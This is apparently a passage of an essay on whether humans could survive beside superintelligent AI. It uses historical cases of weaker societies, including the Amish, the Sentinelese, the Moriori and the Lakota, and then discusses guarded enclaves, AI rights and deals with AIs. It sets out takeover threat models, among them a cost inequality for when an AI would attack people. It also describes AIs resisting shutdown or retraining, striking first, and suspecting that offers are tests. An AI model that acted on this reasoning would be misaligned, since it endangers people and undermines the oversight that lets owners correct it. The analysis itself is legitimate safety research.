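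The American government made the same demands of the Amish as of everyone else, including taxes. In 1961 tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, while he was ploughing. He had refused to pay social security tax because he considered it a form of insurance, and thought Christians should rely on God and one another instead. Newspapers took his side. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed people in religious groups that object to insurance and look after their own members, if they give up the benefits. The exemption covers only groups that have existed since 1950, so a community founded today to escape modern life could not use it.

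The dispute over schools reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and it had fined Jonas Yoder and two other fathers for taking theirs out after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15. According to *The Accommodation Regime*, a textbook chapter on religious freedom, the state argued that schooling gives children economic opportunities and teaches civic values. The court ruled for the fathers. It accepted that missing a year or two of school would not harm the children's health, leave them unable to support themselves, or "materially detract from the welfare of society", according to the central passage of the ruling, reproduced in Mormonr's *SCOTUS rules that Amish children don't need to attend public school*.

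The court therefore protected the Amish partly because doing so placed almost no burden on other people. In a 1982 case the burden looked greater, and the court refused an Amish employer's request to be excused from social security tax on his workers' wages. It reasoned that a tax system could not function if every religious group could opt out. Congress granted a limited exemption six years later.

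War put more strain on this tolerance. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists the draft among the laws from which the Amish are exempt, though during the Vietnam War many Amish men had to do two years of civilian work instead. In 1918, before such arrangements were well established, two brothers from a related church, the Hutterites, died in military custody after refusing to wear uniforms. Nearly all the Hutterite colonies in the United States then moved to Canada.

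The Amish also needed outsiders to defend them in court. They generally avoid lawsuits, so a Lutheran minister organised Yoder's defence and a Catholic lawyer argued it. The Amish still rely on the surrounding society for hospitals, roads, police and customers. In the largest settlements, most men no longer farm for a living. Elizabethtown College's list of reasons for starting new settlements includes affordable farmland and governments, services and economies that suit the Amish way of life. The Amish buy that land on the open market, and couldn't afford it if rents rose as fast as they might in a fully automated economy.

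Accommodating the Amish might eventually cost the United States more as their population grows. They are now roughly one in 800 Americans, and their number doubles about every twenty years. At that rate there would be more than 13 million in a century, and Congress might reconsider exempting them from Social Security.

### One law, two islands

North Sentinel is a forested island about ten kilometres wide, two hours by boat from the main Andaman Island. India estimates that 50 people live there, but a reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament, gave the 2001 census count as 39. Editorji's *Census 2027* (2025) reports that officials may use thermal imaging in the next census to count the islanders without landing.

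The Sentinelese have good reason to avoid visitors. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took six of them to Port Blair, the colonial capital. The two adults fell ill and died, and he sent the four children home with presents. Elsewhere in the Andamans, diseases from outsiders helped reduce the Great Andamanese population by as much as 99 percent, according to a Survival International estimate quoted in Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe*.

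Indian officials used to bring sacks of coconuts to North Sentinel, but now follow a policy of "eyes on, hands off". NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019) describes a reserve that covers the island and the sea within five kilometres of it, monitored by coast guard ships, aircraft and police boats. The maximum prison sentence for entering such a reserve was originally one year, and Andaman Sheekha reported in 2012 that an amendment would raise it to seven.

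Outsiders still reach the island. In 2018 the Sentinelese killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had evaded the patrols. Another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed for five minutes in March 2025 with a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, hoping to become a YouTube star. He served 25 days in jail and paid a fine of about $161. Police arrested two fishermen near the island in February 2026. Even on a short visit, someone with measles could do more damage than someone with a gun, because the islanders probably have little immunity to the disease.

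Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in the official visits between 1986 and 2004, now thinks India should resume carefully regulated meetings, if only to warn the Sentinelese that others may disturb them. Survival International replies that the Sentinelese have made it clear they do not want contact. The neighbouring Jarawas show that contact does not always end in collapse. They began visiting nearby settlements in the late 1990s and have since had outbreaks of measles, but by 2019 their recorded population was 514. A road now runs through their forest, and they had 19 confrontations with outsiders in ten years, while the Sentinelese had one.

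North Sentinel seems safe for now, partly because nobody powerful wants it. Great Nicobar, a much larger island to the south, has the same legal protection. Both appear in a list of reserves issued in 1957 under *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*. But Great Nicobar is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and India's government plans to build a large port there.

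The project overlaps the places where the Shompen live and forage, and they have not consented to it, according to Manish Chandi, a researcher who has worked with the islands' tribes for decades (Mongabay, *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar*, 2026). The 1956 regulation gives them little protection. It allows the islands' chief administrator to change a reserve's boundaries, and to give unoccupied land within it to outsiders if that is "in the public interest", which the administrator alone decides.

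Chandi also points out that the reserves contain some of the richest wildlife in the islands, because nobody has logged or settled them. A protector might therefore keep an enclave for reasons unrelated to its inhabitants. That would help the inhabitants as long as the protector cared about the wildlife and saw no conflict between the wildlife and the people.

### Uncontacted peoples elsewhere

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in ten countries that avoid contact with outsiders. Brazil has 124 of them, and 95 percent live in the Amazon. Logging threatens nearly 65 percent of the groups, mining more than 40 percent, drug gangs more than 30 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent. Missionaries are trying to reach more than a sixth. Survival International believes almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years if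 these activities continue.

Survival International is an advocacy organisation for uncontacted Indigenous peoples, and it describes the report as part of its campaign. Its count is still one of the broadest so far, according to the Associated Press article *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (PBS, 2025). The warning that these groups could vanish within ten years deserves more caution, because it depends on what loggers, miners and governments do next, and because a "threat" can mean anything from a planned railway to armed men already in the forest.

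The land of the Hongana Manyawa is an example of how quickly a place can become valuable. About 500 of them live without outside contact on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, above deposits of nickel, a metal used in stainless steel and electric-car batteries. Survival International says that mining companies had known about them for at least a dozen years and had ignored or denied their presence. After the organization began a campaign in 2023, one of the main partners in a mining project there withdrew, but mining continued.

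Brazil has reserved about 13 percent of its land for Indigenous peoples, who make up less than 1 percent of its population, but it has not kept illegal miners and loggers out of many of the reserves. On 16 November 2026, about twenty isolated Awá approached a village in the Arariboia reserve, which they share with the Guajajara, another Indigenous people. According to Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026), some of the children and older people looked very thin. The Guajajara reportedly gave them food, and the Awá returned to the forest.

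These Awá had not come so close to other people in decades, and they came in a month when they usually have plenty of water and game. Sarah Shenker of Survival International said they had asked for yams, but cautioned that nobody could know why they came without hearing it from them. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency said it had activated a contingency plan and would continue to respect the group's right to decide for itself. That is hard even for a well-meaning agency, because it can't ask the group what it wants.

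The Guajajara have also organised patrols to keep loggers out of the forest. They are far weaker than the Brazilian state, but they know the area, have telephones and can vote. Several other isolated groups have neighbours who report invasions on their behalf.

### The Moriori

For centuries the Moriori had no stronger neighbours, because nobody else could reach their islands. By tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku had forbidden them to kill one another, and they settled quarrels with a fight that stopped at first blood. This worked well while they were isolated.

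Seal hunters and whalers began to arrive after 1791, and their diseases had reduced the Moriori to about 1,700 by 1835. Late that year, around 900 Māori from two New Zealand tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship with guns, clubs and axes. Wars on the mainland had driven them from their homes, and they had heard that the Chathams had plenty of food and people who did not fight. The Moriori men held a council. Some of the younger ones wanted to attack while they still outnumbered the newcomers, but the elders insisted on keeping Nunuku's law, and the council decided to offer to share the islands.

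The newcomers attacked before the Moriori could make the offer. They killed about 300 and enslaved the rest, forbidding them to marry one another. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. The attackers were a closely related people whose ancestors had come from the same islands in Polynesia. Their advantage was fairly small, mainly guns, experience of war and the willingness to use both, but it was enough because nothing restrained them.

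Britain annexed the Chathams in 1842, several years after abolishing slavery in most of its empire. In theory, the Moriori then had the protection of the strongest state in the world, but Britain sent no magistrate until 1855, and the Moriori remained enslaved until 1863. In 1870 a court awarded about 97 percent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga because they had conquered it, although most of them had already returned to the mainland.

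Moriori descendants survive. In 2020 New Zealand's government signed a settlement with them that included an apology and NZ$18 million.

### The Lakota and the Black Hills

The Lakota were much better at fighting. Between 1866 and 1868, they and their allies forced the US army to abandon three forts along a route to the Montana goldfields. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), the United States reserved a large territory for their "absolute and undisturbed use". It included the Black Hills, which the Lakota consider sacred. A later sale of the land would be valid only if three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

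In 1874 an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. The country was in a depression, and thousands of prospectors set out. At first the army removed some of them. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, and when the Lakota refused, President Ulysses Grant quietly ordered the army to stop keeping miners out. The Lakota and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but they still lost the hills.

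The army won the war that followed, and Congress also used food to pressure the Lakota. Settlers and hide hunters were destroying the buffalo herds, and many Lakota already depended on government rations, which had begun as compensation for lost hunting grounds. In August 1876, Congress voted to stop the rations unless the Lakota gave up the Black Hills. About a tenth of the men signed the agreement, well short of the required three-quarters, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

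In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had taken the Black Hills without paying a fair price and owed the Sioux about $17 million plus more than a century of interest. The Sioux refused the money because they want the land. The fund now holds more than $1 billion, and some of the people who could claim it live in one of the poorest places in the country.

Between 1868 and 1877 the treaty became harder to keep; Americans had not become crueller. Giving up the Black Hills would have done the United States little harm, since the 7.3 million acres it took were about 0.4 percent of its territory, excluding Alaska. But prospectors wanted that land in particular, and they lost nothing by breaking a promise that other people had made.

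### The societies that nobody can visit

Any selection of such cases is likely to be too encouraging, because surviving societies are easier to study than vanished ones. Researchers can measure Amish birth rates or interview a Moriori elder, but a people that died out before anyone wrote down its name leaves at most some tools and a few words in a neighbour's language.

The Brazilian anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro found records of 230 Indigenous groups in Brazil in 1900, of which 87 had disappeared by 1957. His count suggests that more than a third of the groups were lost in 57 years, and it leaves out the four centuries before 1900, when far more people died. Someone who visited only the remaining 143 groups might have overestimated how often small societies survive.

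The Amish are a small society that has survived beside a much stronger one, but only in North America. Their church began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s, and its European congregations had all disappeared by the late 1930s, mostly by merging with other Mennonites. The branch that moved to North America found cheap land, a constitution that protected religion and plenty of space, none of which it had created.

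### Animals after humans arrived

Fossils give a more complete record because they include species that died out. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used fossils to estimate what happens to existing species when a much more capable one appears. The estimates are meant as a starting point for forecasts about superhuman AI, which people can then adjust for the ways AI is different.

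About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans reached their part of the world, between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. But humans are only one of the species that might count as unusually intelligent. As far as Freitas-Groff could tell, no other ape has caused widespread extinctions, so the average damage per great ape species is the human figure divided by eight, the number of living great ape species. Averaging over all 450 primate species gives a much smaller figure.

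| Extinctions | Humans alone | Average per great ape species | Average per primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna after humans arrived | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals after humans arrived | 34% | 4% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

Freitas-Groff also looked at mammals that people had brought to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and plant-eaters had no effect. A weighted average of all these figures, adjusted to cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears, gives a chance of extinction of about 7 percent in the study's summary and 8 percent in its detailed section. The individual estimates range from zero to 67 percent.

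The average hides the most important choice, which is whether to compare the arrival of superhuman AI to that of humans or that of a typical primate. The megafauna figure is 50 percent for humans and 450 times lower for a typical primate. Including gorillas and lemurs makes sense for estimating what moderately clever animals do, but less sense for a superintelligence, which by definition could do nearly all the intellectual work that let humans spread across the world. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking that the estimates are too low, but notes that humans, unlike mammoths, may get to design their successors.

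There are also reasons to think 50 percent is too high. Researchers still disagree about how many of the large animals would have died out from climate change alone. The figure is also the share of species that died out, which is not the same as the chance that a particular species will. Mammoths were few and bred slowly. People breed slowly too, but there are eight billion of them, spread across every continent, and they can understand what is happening to them.

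Australia lost nearly nine-tenths of its genera (groups of related species) of large animals, while Africa lost only about a fifth. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans for hundreds of thousands of years as people slowly became better hunters, whereas Australian animals suddenly met skilled hunters. If that is right, how quickly the gap opened mattered as well as its size, which would be a bad sign for people facing an industry that doubles every year.

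Extinction is also a poor measure of how the survivors are doing. Humans now use about half of the world's land. Most wild mammal species still exist in what remains, but monitored wildlife populations have shrunk by an average of 69 percent since 1970, according to an index Freitas-Groff cites. Across all the comparisons in the study, including some with governments and earlier inventions, the average chance of human extinction by 2070 is 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on the method, while the average share of human resources that AI would control is 16 to 26 percent.

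That gap would fit a left-behind future rather well, but it comes mainly from comparisons with organisations and with the share of work that machines can already do. Those comparisons are weak evidence of how a stronger party treats a weaker one. In the species comparison alone, the fifty-year averages are almost the same, at about 7 percent for extinction and 6 percent for lost resources.

### What carries over to machines?

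Stronger human societies shared a biology with the people they overwhelmed, which both harmed and helped those people. Survival International says that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. Machines don't carry human diseases, so contact with them wouldn't bring that danger unless they chose to release one. But humans also need the same air and water. A mining company that poisons a river also poisons its own workers, who may complain, while machines could make a valley uninhabitable for people without noticing a problem.

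Stronger societies also often gained from contact. Americans buy Amish furniture, and traders bought buffalo robes from the Lakota for decades. A superintelligence might want nothing that people make. That would remove a reason to be friendly, but also a motive for cruelty like that of the invaders of the Chathams, who enslaved the Moriori for their labour. However, some Moriori probably survived because they were useful as workers, and captors who didn't need labour might have killed them all.

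Perhaps the most important difference is that strong societies contained people who spoke up for the weak. A minister and a lawyer defended the Amish, newspapers defended Byler's right to his horses, and campaigners embarrassed at least one company into leaving Halmahera. They succeeded because judges, voters and customers could imagine being treated the same way, or at least felt ashamed. Developers train AIs on much writing by such people, so some AIs might speak up for humans. But if all the AIs ran on copies of one model, they might share the same blind spot and none of them might object.

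Sympathy also tends to come late. The Lakota waited 103 years for the Supreme Court to rule in their favour, and the Moriori waited 185 for their settlement. These delays were terrible for the people who lived through them, but the land and some descendants were still there at the end. If the owners of an industry that doubled every year took a century to feel sympathy, there might be no descendants left to receive an apology.

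However, protecting a weaker society could be far less of a burden for a superintelligence than it has been for any human state. North Sentinel covers about 60 square kilometres, or one part in 55,000 of India's land. Greenblatt estimated that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an expanding AI's eventual resources, a share at least 18,000 times smaller than the island's share of India's land. India also has to pay sailors and police officers to guard the island, while a superintelligence could keep a drone over every beach and watch without its attention lapsing.

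The Black Hills are a reason not to rely too much on that comparison. The United States would have lost very little by giving them up, but it could not or would not restrain the citizens who wanted them. A single superintelligence with no rivals would have nobody like those citizens to restrain, so a small preference for keeping people alive might be enough. If many AIs were competing, each would compare the value of a valley where people lived with its own holdings rather than with the whole universe, and the AI that most wanted the valley might not be the one that had promised to protect it.

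## Could a human enclave be both protected and self-governing?

An AI protecting a valley full of people would have to decide how much freedom to allow them. If they could do whatever they liked, they might build a second superintelligence, which might attack their protector, or a weapon that killed everyone in the valley. The AI would therefore have a reason to watch them and intervene, but each intervention would reduce their self-government.

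### When is peace worth it to the stronger side?

Soares thought an indifferent AI would find it easier to remove people than to watch them forever. Whether he is right depends on how much the AI would lose by watching and by attacking. Salib and Goldstein (2024) show in *AI Rights for Human Safety* how the losses from war can favour peace. Suppose two sides can fight over everything they own. A war would destroy 20 percent of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40 percent.

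Similar reasoning applies to a protector far stronger than the people, once it includes the danger of leaving them free. Suppose an attack has a chance *l* of failing disastrously and would destroy a share *d* of the AI's resources. Leaving people alone means giving up a share *s* for them to live on, spending a share *g* on guards, and accepting a chance *r* that they will build something that defeats the AI. When all these numbers are small, even an indifferent AI does better to leave people alone if

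*s* + *g* + *r* < *l* + *d*.

Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, so *s* would hardly matter to an AI that already had the rest. The risk *r* could matter a great deal. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and would destroy a millionth of the AI's resources. If unwatched people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of building a successful rival, the AI would do better to attack. If guards cut that chance to one in ten million and used a ten-millionth of the AI's resources, it would do better not to attack. The figures are invented, but they show how guards could save people's lives while limiting their freedom.

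The terms might get worse over time. As the AI's weapons improved, *l* and *d* would shrink, and *r* would have to shrink too for peace to remain the better choice. Part of the drop in *r* would happen on its own, because a rival that started decades late would be less dangerous, but the rest would have to come from closer monitoring.

Closing the data centres would not be enough for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls roughly threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need about two. The trend can't continue forever, and it depends on a large research industry that an enclave would not have. Still, a protector that began by banning data centres might eventually have to inspect household devices such as games consoles.

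Even a kind protector would have reason to interfere in an enclave whose residents could build dangerous weapons. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine that superintelligence leads to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. They think containing it could require extreme surveillance. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone in an enclave used such a device, the enclave would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a millennium. An AI that loved the residents could not ignore this danger, even though an AI worried only about a rival could.

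### Several guards for every resident

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman answered Soares by proposing several superintelligent guards for each person. If each person had five guards, each running on 100 watts, about as much as a human body, guarding 8 billion people would take 4 terawatts. That is a fifth of the power humanity uses today and about one part in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. In Shulman's scenario, the guards could stop any dangerous physical act and control every computer while people lived in great comfort.

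One sceptic in the debate doubted that this would work for the 10³⁶ years that life might last. A mathematical genius might work out in their head how to build an AI, then find an unwatched place to build it. Even over the Sun's remaining five billion years, guards with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each year would almost certainly fail at least once. But a single failure need not be a disaster for an AI that already had the resources of many stars. Perfect security is therefore hard to promise, but this risk gives the AI little reason to kill people in the first million years.

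In one hypothetical enclave, 20,000 people live in a mountain valley with insect-sized guards in every room. The residents elect a council, raise taxes, and run their own schools and courts. They can ban cars, practise any religion and insult the protector in the newspaper, but they cannot own a powerful computer, keep a private gene laboratory or receive an uninspected parcel. If a girl wires forty old games consoles together in a barn, they won't switch on. A doctor who wants to grow a virus to make a vaccine receives a finished vaccine instead, so nobody in the valley learns how to make vaccines.

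The guards would also have to decide what to do about ordinary crime. If they can stop any physical act, they can stop a stabbing, but doing so would mean taking over much of the valley's policing, and parents may soon ask them to stop the drinking as well. If they don't intervene, they let people die whom they could easily have saved. The residents might vote for the guards to prevent murders but ignore fistfights, and the guards could respect that vote. This would be a real form of self-government, but it would last only as long as the guards kept respecting the residents' votes.

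| What the guards control | What residents can do freely | What might get past the guards |
|---|---|---|
| The border | Almost anything, including private research | An AI or weapon made from local materials |
| The border, chips and laboratory equipment | Farm, teach, worship and hold trials in private | Hidden stockpiles and clever new methods |
| Everything people do | Whatever the guards allow | Very little |
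| What people want | Whatever the guards have led them to want | Almost nothing |

An AI guard might protect residents' privacy better than a human police officer. Its designers could make it report only evidence of a forbidden project and delete everything else it saw. But the residents couldn't check that it had deleted the rest.

### Who writes the list of forbidden things?

People can govern themselves fairly well while an outside power forbids them certain weapons. The Åland Islands, between Finland and Sweden, have about 30,000 mostly Swedish-speaking residents. In 1921 the League of Nations left the islands under Finnish rule but secured guarantees for their language and self-government. Ten countries also agreed that nobody should fortify the islands. The islanders have their own parliament, restrict who may buy land, and do not have to serve in the Finnish army.

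This arrangement has lasted for over a century partly because the list of forbidden things is short, and forts and naval bases are easy to see without searching people's homes. An enclave would be in a similar position if building a superintelligence took a huge factory, but if it took only a few chips and a good idea, the guards would have to search homes.

The list could also grow. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have some legal rights, but they would withhold three that people value highly. They think a right to self-improvement could suddenly make AIs much stronger, a right to reproduce could let them outnumber people, and a right to privacy could let them hide new abilities. They argue that wars are more likely when each side is unsure how strong the other is. A superintelligent protector that saw people as a threat could use the same arguments to limit their education, family size and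 private conversation.

In his draft book *Wisdom at the Brink*, the historian Michael Bess (2018) imagines two versions of life under such protection. In the first, set in 2114, one party controls all the robots. Everybody has a comfortable income and opposition groups may hold rallies, but there are no real elections. In the second, set in 2119, the United Nations holds the robots in trust for all humankind. The robots track hardware purchases, hidden payments and patterns in encrypted messages to catch people trying to build superintelligence, who are then imprisoned for life.

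The narrator of the 2119 story once lived on a commune in an Oregon forest that kept goats and chickens and had no robots, but he left because he was bored. The commune resembles a protected enclave, and its members seem free enough, since they choose how to live and can leave. They have no direct say over the monitoring around them, but they can appeal to human delegates at the United Nations. Under the one-party government of 2114, they would instead have to rely on its leader's good nature.

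Even the delegates have less power than they appear to. The narrator has watched them debate the machines' proposals and agree each time. The proposals may be good, but the delegates could not easily tell a good proposal from a bad one backed by excellent arguments, and after enough years of agreeing they might find it hard to refuse.

### Dividing Earth and space

Writers on the subject have suggested several arrangements that could stop a stronger party from changing the terms at will.

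| Arrangement | Who enforces it | Why the strong might keep to it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide Earth and space early | The parties to the agreement | Each can still hurt the others | One party outgrows the rest |
| Give AIs rights and enforceable contracts | Courts, and police who may be AIs | Trade is worth more to them than war | People have nothing left to sell |
| Train AIs to protect human choice | The AIs | They want to | The training fails, or their owners retrain them |
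| Balance several AI powers | Each power checks the others | An attack would provoke the rest | One wins, or they share the enclave out |

The simplest division would leave Earth to people and most of space to machines. Moravec's exit rule, which required anyone who wanted to become a machine to leave the planet, was an early version. Machines would get almost all the matter and sunlight in the solar system, so they would have little to gain by breaking the agreement once their industry had moved off Earth. The danger would be greatest before then, while they still needed Earth's mines and factories.

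Existing law barely covers who could take Mercury apart to build solar collectors. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, while a 2015 American law lets companies own the materials they extract there. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting work on a legal framework for property in space before a race to grab resources begins.

A border around Earth would not be enough, because machines outside it could block the sunlight. Under English law, someone whose window has received daylight for twenty years can acquire a right to stop a neighbour from building in front of it. An enclave on Earth would need a similar right to light, along with limits on heat and on anything that might fall from orbit.

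People could also claim a larger share of space. One percent of the Sun's output is about 22 million times the energy Earth receives from it, enough to power a great many defenders. But machines would gain more by taking a larger claim, and the claim protects people only if the defenders obey them. A small claim that nobody else wants might be safer for people who have no reliable AIs of their own.

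In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. They mostly kept to the agreement, since each had ships that could harm the other. England, France and the Netherlands ignored it once they had enough ships. Nobody had consulted the people who lived on either side of the line. An agreement between great powers or AIs could also last for a long time without protecting an enclave, unless one of the parties needed the enclave's consent.

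### Contracts that make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which companies own their AIs and may switch them off or retrain them. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's has a reason to resist. This gives the owner a stronger reason to switch it off quickly, which in turn gives the AI a stronger reason to strike first. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

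Humans and AIs could not solve this by signing a treaty. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) point out that if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other, nobody would be left to sue. AIs would also find it hard to trust a right not to be switched off, because people would gain by cancelling it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms, as companies can. An AI might trade a cancer cure for computing time, then make thousands of other small deals. Courts could enforce each one, and both sides would have more to lose from war as the deals continued.

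Suppose trade with people is worth 1 unit to an AI this year, and it values each later year's trade 5 percent less than the year before. Trade that lasts forever is then worth 20 units, so the AI would lose more than it gained from an attack that ended the trade and brought it 15. If machines take over most of what people used to sell and the trade shrinks to a tenth, keeping the peace is worth only 2 units, less than the attack would gain. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would do little good once people had nothing worth buying. They think this could take a long time if AIs are short of chips, which people don't need to survive, but that AIs short of energy might prefer to let people starve.

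Salib and Goldstein divide AIs by strength. Weak AIs are easy to control without giving them rights, and extremely strong ones have no reason to bargain, so "we are dead either way". Rights help with AIs in between, which could do serious damage but might lose a war. Once such AIs have money, a court can fine them for buying weapons or improving themselves without permission. But an AI might use its property to become too strong for any court. Salib and Goldstein think rights would still prevent more wars than they caused. They may be right, but a left-behind scenario begins after some AIs have become too strong for courts to control. Contracts could help people reach that point alive and on better terms, but would give an enclave little protection afterwards.

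*Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a related case for freeing AIs while they are weak. The first AIs with goals of their own probably couldn't seize power, so they would look for other ways to get what they wanted, and freedom would give them a peaceful one.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill also favours deals with AIs. He suggests paying them for their work, and perhaps offering one a million dollars if it can show that its goals are not what its developers intended. Such deals work much better with risk-averse AIs. If the world economy is worth roughly a quadrillion dollars, as he estimates, an AI that valued every dollar equally and had an even chance of taking over would want $500 trillion to give up the attempt, while most people would accept far less.

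How much a cautious AI would accept to keep the peace depends on its chance of taking over. Suppose it values each doubling of its wealth equally and would be left with $1 million if it failed. With an even chance of success, it would accept about $32 billion. With a 99 percent chance, it would want about $813 trillion, or four-fifths of the world's wealth. Caution therefore makes an AI willing to settle for little only while it has a substantial chance of losing. After it had won, the same caution could make it stricter with a human enclave, since it would dislike even a tiny chance that people there were building a rival.

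MacAskill also discussed why an AI might distrust a good offer: it usually cannot sue over a broken promise, and it may suspect that the offer is a test its developers have already run 10,000 times. People who hoped to trade their cooperation later would need to keep their promises to AIs from the start.

### AIs that want to protect human choice

An AI trained to value people's freedom might protect them even if it gained nothing. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose the narrower goal of designing AI agents to obey human laws. Legal scholars used to imagine programmers turning each law into code because they assumed computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. Today's models can, so an AI could in principle read an enclave's charter and apply it to a case its drafters had never considered.

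Robots that obey the law protect an enclave only as well as the law does. India's regulation for the Andaman and Nicobar Islands lets an administrator redraw the reserves, and a perfectly law-abiding robot would help him do it. The enclave's charter would have to deny the people who command the robots the power to make some changes, and the robots would have to refuse orders to ignore the charter.

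MacAskill described to Wiblin a range of possible AIs. At one end is an AI that does whatever its user wants, like a hammer. At the other is an AI with entirely its own goals, which helps only if it wants to or gets paid. The first kind would be a poor guardian for an enclave, because a great power could use it to break in. The second might defend the enclave for reasons that had nothing to do with the residents. MacAskill favors AIs between these extremes, with some concern for others but no particular moral view to promote.

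Even a guardian that valued human choice would have to decide whose choice to protect. Suppose 70 percent of the valley's residents vote to let in advanced AI, but the other 30 percent came there to escape it. Or suppose parents forbid their children to learn about the outside world. The guardian could insist that anyone may leave, which seems a sensible minimum, but the parents might regard that as the end of their community. A guardian that took its security duties seriously would also have to overrule a unanimous vote to build a superintelligence.

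Developers cannot yet reliably train such a guardian, because good behaviour learned in one kind of situation does not always carry over to another. But it is the only one of the four arrangements that could still work after people had lost all their bargaining power.

### Several guardians instead of one

If a single guardian changed its mind, people would have nobody to appeal to. Several AI powers could restrain one another, and MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country developing superintelligence alone. If five countries wrote the rules for their AIs together, none would want the AIs to help another country's leader stage a coup. If each country independently had a 20 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship, the chance that all five did would be about 0.03 percent, and the chance that at least three did would be about 6 percent. The true figures would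 be higher, because a crisis that pushed one democracy towards dictatorship would probably push the others too.

Bess expects rivalry between separate AI powers to be unstable. One may pull ahead, the rest may unite against it, or they may keep competing for position indefinitely. If two AI powers started with equally large industries, and one's doubled every 12 months while the other's doubled every 13, the first would be 1.7 times as large after ten years and 14 times as large after fifty. Maintaining a balance would therefore require deliberate measures, such as sharing technology or limiting growth.

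Even a stable balance of power might harm whoever lives in the middle. Siam benefited because Britain and France wanted a buffer between them. But Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared that another would gain too much from Poland's weakness, so in 1772 each took a piece. Two more partitions eliminated the Polish state by 1795. AI powers that could negotiate quickly and verify one another's promises might find it easier to divide a human enclave than to defend it.

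Bess gives some reason to hope that a dominant power may restrain itself even without a rival to balance it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to build a world empire, and Mikhail Gorbachev let Eastern Europe go without sending in tanks. The American case is limited evidence, because the country had only about fifty bombs in 1948 and could hardly have occupied the Soviet Union. Gorbachev's is better evidence that rulers may give up power they could have kept, though it helped that the empire had become expensive.

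### Promises made while people still have something to offer

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them begins before AI dramatically accelerates technology. As long as nobody knows which country will win, each has a reason to guarantee something to the losers, because it may be one of them. Governments also need people's consent while people still run the factories and armies, but people will lose that leverage once machines replace them.

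They might also have very little time to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century's events compressed into ten years, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. It would be better to settle an enclave's borders, its right to sunlight and the limits on its guards before events speed up that much.

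Surrendering real power early in exchange for a vague assurance would be a mistake. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, which limited the weapons' usefulness to Ukraine. Even so, Ukraine had nothing comparable to bargain with when Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. People who controlled chip factories or data centres would do well to give them up in stages, and only as the other side built protections that it could not easily remove.

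A promise from today's AIs might not bind the AIs that replace them. If an AI keeps its word only because breaking it would harm its interests, a stronger successor may decide that it can break the promise safely. An AI that values keeping the promise for its own sake has a reason to build successors that value it too, just as it would try to pass on its other goals. It may also do this better than human governments, because it could test a successor thoroughly before handing over power. The most important guarantee may therefore be a say in what AIs value, which people would need to secure while they can still insist on it.

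Permanent promises can also lock in mistakes. MacAskill warned Wiblin against permanently fixing today's best guess about a good future, and prefers arrangements that leave people able to correct mistakes. A charter that protected "biological humans" as its drafters understood the term might one day exclude residents whose parents had altered their genes. The American constitution offers a possible compromise. Under it, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, and an enclave's charter could likewise allow changes only if the residents agreed. A clause of this kind in the Lakota treaty failed to protect the Lakota, so the guards would have to want to enforce it and refrain from talking the residents into giving it up.

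## If people survive but no longer shape the future, is that a catastrophe?

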